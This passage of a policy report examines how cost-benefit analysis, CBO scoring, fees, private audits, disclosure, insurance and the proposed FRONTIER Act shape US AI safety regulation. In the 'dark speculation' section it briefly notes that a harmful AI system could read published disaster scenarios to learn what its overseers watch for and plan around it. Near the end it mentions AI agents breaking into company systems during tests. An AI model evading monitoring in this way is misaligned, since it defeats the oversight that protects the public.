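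The social cost of carbon is a third precedent. Officials from several agencies worked it out under Obama without public comment or outside review, and critics used that against it. For this reason, Livermore wants the Catastrophic Risk Review to be more open.

The review could give an AI bill an official estimate of its benefits before Congress voted on it. For the Testing Act, OIRA would ask the Commerce Department what a grid attack might cost, how likely it was and how much testing might help. OIRA would recommend the tests to Congress if they looked worthwhile, but otherwise the bill's sponsors would face an unfavorable official review.

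The main obstacle is staffing. OIRA has only about fifty employees, and since Livermore wrote in 2022 it has also had to review the independent commissions' rules. Livermore warns that adding the proposed review to OIRA's existing work would probably fail, and wants Congress to fund more staff. A president who opposed new regulation could also cancel the review or use it to look for rules to repeal. Under the ten-for-one order now in force, an agency that accepted one of the review's recommendations might still have to find ten rules to cut.

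### Changes to Circular A-4 and routine break-even analysis

When the White House drafted a new Circular A-4 in 2023, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, sent comments on how agencies should treat catastrophes. LawAI welcomed a footnote in the draft that encouraged analysts to consider the costs of a catastrophic risk to future generations, and asked for stronger instructions:

- Every analysis should cover a minimum number of years.
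- The "important" and "likely" effects that analysts must count should include catastrophes of very low probability.
- Analysts should treat future generations as a separate group when they work out who gains and who loses.
- The discount rate should fall to zero for some irreversible harms.
- A rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk should get a full review even if it costs little.

Analysts discount future money because people can invest money today and have more later. LawAI argues for a zero discount rate on some irreversible losses, because nobody can invest an extinct species or an exhausted resource. At that rate, a billion dollars of irreversible damage in fifty years would count as a billion dollars today, instead of $228 million at a 3 per cent rate. But a permanent loss of $1 a year would also add up to an infinite sum, which would justify spending any amount to prevent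 it. LawAI limits the idea to a narrow set of cases, and analysts would still need a rule for where to stop counting.

LawAI also praised the British government's guidance for including the chance of a catastrophe in its discount rate. That is a poor model for valuing prevention, because a greater danger raises the rate and makes future benefits count for less. The guidance includes the chance because a disaster might wipe out a project's returns.

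The proposal on review would have made the most difference to AI. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting rule, at about $503,000 a year, cost too little to require a full analysis. LawAI's test would have required the department to write one and estimate the benefits. This would have added cost and delay. If the analysis had cost as much as the average one in California, it would have cost more than two years of the rule's paperwork.

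President Trump revoked the 2023 circular that LawAI wanted to improve, but the White House budget office could still adopt the ideas in a new version. It could make break-even analysis routine without changing much, since the 2003 guidance already recommends it when important benefits can't be expressed in dollars.

CBO could also give legislators a break-even figure next to each cost estimate. It would need only its own estimate of the mandate's cost and a list of disasters of different sizes. A mandate costing $214 million a year, the present threshold, would break even if it prevented one $500 billion disaster about every 2,300 years, or one $10 billion disaster about every 47 years. Legislators could then debate whether the bill would prevent disasters that often.

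If CBO chose which disaster to compare with each bill, it would be taking part in the debate over that bill, because a large enough disaster makes any bill look cheap. It could protect its neutrality by using the same list of disasters for every bill. Members would still have to guess how likely each disaster was and how much the bill would reduce the risk.

### Dark Speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose improving those guesses with a method they call dark speculation. One group writes detailed stories of disasters that have not happened, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be.

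The idea comes from the federal terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the Treasury asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta on a Tuesday morning in September 2023. It specified the street corner, bomb size, wind direction and affected neighbourhoods. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, but an insurer knows which buildings it covers in Atlanta and can add up the claims.

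The Treasury asked mainly about losses. Under dark speculation, the underwriters would also estimate the probability. The process would run in rounds:

1. An agency, an insurer or a non-profit organisation writes a scenario as specific as the Atlanta one.
2. Underwriters estimate how often such an event might happen and what it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and adjust their estimates.
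4. The organisation multiplies frequency by cost and adds the result to the total from earlier scenarios and from disasters that have actually happened.
5. It publishes the scenario and the new total.
6. It writes another scenario, and the process starts again.

If the underwriters put the loss in Atlanta at $20 billion and the chance of a similar attack on an American city at 1 in 1,000 a year (both invented figures), the scenario would add $20 million a year to the estimated risk. An analyst who looked only at past attacks would add nothing. In the researchers' model, an analyst without scenarios still has some chance of thinking of the attack. If that chance were one in five, such analysts would count an average of $4 million of the $20 million.

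Underwriters have to price groups of similar attacks, because the chance of a bomb on a particular corner at a particular hour is practically zero. The groups must not overlap, or the total will count some disasters twice.

Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters to control exaggeration. If a writer produces a terrifying story, the underwriters can still give it a very low probability. This fails if the underwriters are frightened too, especially in the early rounds, when one inflated estimate has a large effect on the total. Underwriters also never learn whether they were right about a disaster that does not happen. Random errors make the average less precise without biasing it, but more rounds will not correct a mistake that all the underwriters share. The writers may also keep returning to dramatic events, or to the kinds of disaster they know best.

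The method could help estimate the effect of the rule itself, which is the hardest part of an AI cost-benefit analysis. Carpenter and colleagues want each scenario to include a point where somebody could have prevented the disaster. For the Testing Act, underwriters could price the grid attack twice, with and without compulsory tests. If they thought testing would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 0.8 in 1,000, the tests would be worth $100 million a year. The act costs $150 million, so its costs would exceed its benefits, and supporters could no longer simply assert that it breaks even.

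The $100 million would still be a judgement, but legislators might treat it as a measurement once it appeared in an official document. Publishing the range of the underwriters' answers would reduce that risk. The case for separating writers from underwriters rests on a mathematical model, and Carpenter and colleagues think trying the method is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

Publishing the scenarios is also risky because criminals could learn from them. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system with harmful aims might read them, learn what its overseers were watching for and choose a different plan. They suggest keeping some scenarios private. Outsiders could not then check part of the estimate, which would make the estimate harder to defend in a public rulemaking or in court.

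## How can safety rules be written so that cost tests weigh less?

Legislators who cannot change how officials estimate costs can still change the provisions being estimated. They can charge developers fees to fund the regulator, use private auditors, require companies to provide information instead of adopting safeguards, or rely on lawsuits and insurance. Most of these choices either move the cost into a different estimate or lower it by requiring less of companies. A few statutes go further and forbid regulators to consider cost when they set a standard.

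### One inspection, three scores

Suppose three bills would each have 100 experts inspect eight large AI developers. Each expert costs $240,000 a year, the staff cost CBO used for the Chip Security Act. Under the first bill, the government hires the experts as federal employees and pays them from the budget. Under the second, it hires them but charges the developers for the cost. Under the third, each developer must hire private auditors, and the government pays five federal employees to license those auditors.

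| Yearly figure | Inspectors paid from the budget | Inspectors paid from fees | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending that Congress must appropriate | $24 million | None | $1.2 million |
| Effect on the deficit row | None | About zero, since fees match spending | None |
| Mandate on companies | Close to zero | $24 million | $24 million |
| Total cost | $24 million | $24 million | $25.2 million |

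CBO would report $120 million of agency spending over five years for a bill with budget-funded inspectors and $6 million for one with private auditors, although private auditing costs slightly more overall. Members could not raise an objection over the cost of the audits even if it were ten times as high.

An agency's impact analysis would count most of the cost under any of the three bills, because it includes costs to companies as well as to the government. Moving a cost off the public budget therefore helps a bill in Congress more than it helps a rule under White House review. Companies may pass the cost on to their customers.

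### Regulators that live on fees

Large developers in New York must share the cost of the office that will run the RAISE Act, so the state does not have to fund it from its general budget each year.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, with both public money and fees. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The centre's director could also charge large developers and licensed auditors enough to recover its costs, and spend the fees without a further vote in Congress.

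If eight developers split the full $100 million equally, each would pay $12.5 million a year. That is about 2.5 per cent of revenue for a company just above the draft's $500 million revenue threshold, but trivial for the largest developers. A fee proportional to revenue would be fairer, but the draft leaves that choice to a later rule.

Fees matter because an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate bill that would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Obernolte, called that too little and proposed $100 million in an amendment he then withdrew. The committee's chairman supported a higher figure but wanted to set it "in a manner that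 does not undermine future progress on the bill". He evidently thought a large figure could lose the bill votes, although $100 million is a tiny part of the federal budget.

A fee-funded regulator is harder for a hostile Congress to underfund, but Congress gives up some of its yearly control. The regulator may also hesitate to act against a company that pays an eighth of its budget.

### Private auditors

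The June draft would rely on private "independent verification organisations" for most of the inspecting:

1. The centre licenses an auditor after checking its methods and its independence from the AI industry.
2. Every six months, each developer with more than $500 million in revenue hires a licensed auditor and gives it access to records, staff and systems.
3. The auditor reports to the centre on whether the developer obeyed the law and whether its safety measures are adequate.
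4. Within 30 days, the developer tells the centre what it is changing, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the changes are enough.
5. The centre can revoke the licence of an auditor that fails in its duties. A developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the scheme as a large expansion of the independent audits that most distinguish Illinois's SB 315. Illinois will require one audit a year from 2028. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, even though the audits would have cost the state almost nothing. A low official estimate is therefore not enough to protect an audit rule from its opponents.

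Obernolte and Trahan published the draft to collect comments (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July they introduced its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

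The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates two reviews that the June draft had combined. A large developer would hire a third party each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework was good enough. Judging a framework takes more expertise than checking compliance, so limiting that requirement to these companies keeps the total cost down.

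The main objection to private auditors is that they depend on the companies they audit. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers to link the compliance auditor's pay to the results, and bars either side from holding a financial interest in the other. Congress's auditor, GAO, would report each year on how independent the licensed organisations are and whether there are enough of them. Even under these rules, an auditor with few potential clients could still worry about losing one.

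A regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund, as some critics of company-paid auditing in other industries have proposed. But the government would then collect and spend the money, so it would reappear in the budget score.

Both bills also protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An auditor that carelessly approved a model would owe nothing if the model then did $2 billion of damage to computer systems without hurting anyone. This protection makes audits cheaper, because auditors do not have to insure against such claims, but it also removes a strong reason to be careful. Auditors could still lose their licences, though the FRONTIER Act would spare an auditor that had found the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy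 that the developer ignored. This gives auditors a reason to report flaws.

### Disclosure duties

A law can cost less if it requires companies to describe their safeguards but lets them choose which ones to use. Companies also object less when they have that choice.

The weakness of a disclosure law is that a company can comply by publishing a poor safety plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could also change its plan if a promised safeguard proved expensive, as long as it published its reasons within 30 days. The Commerce Department's minimum requirements for the plans would limit this freedom, but they could also turn a cheap disclosure law into an expensive one after Congress had voted on it.

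Disclosure reduces risk only if somebody uses the information, such as a customer who chooses a safer product or a regulator who spots a pattern of incidents. It may be most useful as preparation for a later rule. Reports of near misses would give analysts some evidence of how often AI systems fail, which they lack when they estimate the benefits of stricter rules.

### Duties that begin when a model becomes dangerous

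A law can also apply its expensive requirements only to models that reach a stated capability, such as carrying out a major cyberattack without human help. Suppose a compulsory 60-day delay would cost a developer $665 million in lost income, as in the earlier example of a delayed Anthropic model. If CBO estimated a 10 per cent chance that a model would reach the capability in a given year, the expected cost would be $66.5 million, well below the mandate threshold. CBO's usual middle estimate would be zero, because the delay probably would not happen.

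A rule whose expensive duty applied mainly when the danger was real would actually cost less for each disaster it prevented.

A rule that applies only once a model has a certain capability depends on good tests. A developer that tests its own models has a financial reason not to find the capability, and a regulator that has had nothing to enforce for years may lack the staff when the rule starts to apply. By then the company has also paid to train the model and will fight hard to release it.

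The FRONTIER Act includes a power of this kind, though it depends on a level of danger rather than a particular capability. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The Secretary would first have to apply any relevant test methods the department had published. If there were none, the Secretary could act without a technical assessment, but the order might be easier to overturn in court.

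Sunset clauses limit a rule's estimated cost by setting a date when it expires. The June draft's main duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so a ten-year estimate would include only three years of costs. But supporters would have to persuade Congress again around 2030, when models will probably be more capable and the companies richer.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

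Liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so it needs no inspectors and adds little to a budget score. But no company can pay for a large enough disaster. A developer with $50 billion in assets loses at most $50 billion, whether its model does $50 billion of damage or $500 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

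Compulsory insurance can restore some of a company's incentive to prevent disasters, because an insurer that must pay for a disaster can charge careless companies more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. But insured companies have less to lose, so they may take more risks, a problem called moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

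According to this analysis, insurance works best for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers can punish a maker of unreliable products by leaving, but bystanders can't. Insurers might also correct several problems in frontier AI. Companies are racing for market share, founders tend to be overconfident, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals.

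Trout warns that ordinary insurance would not be enough, and recommends a law with three features:

- It would cover only catastrophic risks, which standard policies usually exclude.
- It would encourage a few major developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others.
- It would ban "pure captives", insurers that belong to the single company they insure, because such a company is still bearing its own risk.

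A broad requirement to hold some insurance would do less, because insurers competing for business have sometimes charged too little for a risk or accepted superficial compliance in place of real precautions. Trout's employer underwrites AI risks and has an interest in such laws, though it did not fund the research.

An insurance mandate would look more expensive the more dangerous insurers thought AI was. Suppose eight developers must each hold $10 billion of coverage. If insurers put the chance of a full payout at 1 in 1,000 a year, the premiums would total at least $80 million. At 1 in 100, they would total at least $800 million, nearly four times CBO's threshold. Most of the premium pays for damage that somebody would otherwise bear. An agency's analysis could count that as a benefit, but a mandate estimate doesn't.

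Governments can also offer protection from liability in exchange for safety duties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme run by private certifiers, which the government would authorise and oversee. Developers who join would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for damages) when customers misuse their models. Because the scheme is voluntary, its safety duties would not count as a mandate. Several certifiers would compete on cost and method, with safeguards against competing by lowering standards.

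Developers would gain at the expense of people harmed by a customer's misuse, who could no longer recover damages from the developer. CBO has treated the loss of an existing right to sue as a mandate in other bills, but it would probably estimate a low cost here because courts have awarded so little for AI misuse.

### Standards that exclude cost

The Clean Air Act tells EPA to set national limits for common pollutants at the level needed to protect public health, with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that EPA may not consider cost when it sets those limits. In *Michigan v. EPA*, the mercury case, the Court held that EPA had to consider cost under another part of the act, because Congress had used the words "appropriate and necessary" there.

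Cost still enters the process later. States can consider it when they choose how to meet the limits, and EPA publishes an impact analysis to inform the public. Politicians also read that analysis, and a president can act on cost even when a statute bars the agency from relying on it. In 2011 President Obama told EPA to withdraw a stricter limit on ozone, citing the burden on the economy.

An AI law could copy this approach by requiring developers to keep catastrophic risk below a fixed level, whatever the expense. But nobody can measure whether a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, whereas EPA can monitor the air and has decades of studies on what each pollutant does to people. Such a law would also have no safeguard against very expensive rules that achieve little, a danger it would share with the "adequate protection" exception for nuclear plants.

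The two federal AI bills write a cost-benefit test into the safety standard itself. Auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 5 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $25 billion, so the model passes. A $100 million safeguard that cut the chance to 1 per cent would reduce the expected harm by $20 billion, yet the definition, read literally, would not require it. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the safeguard, because it compares the cost of each extra precaution with the harm it prevents.

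### What experts thought would work

The 24 experts in RAND's 2026 survey preferred measures that would do well on cost tests. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. RAND suggests strengthening the favoured measures with well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

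The survey is weaker evidence for low-cost laws than it appears. Participants judged whether measures were desirable and feasible, so a measure could rank low because they expected Congress to reject it. They also answered in early 2025, before Illinois required audits and before AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, but members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act about 18 months later.
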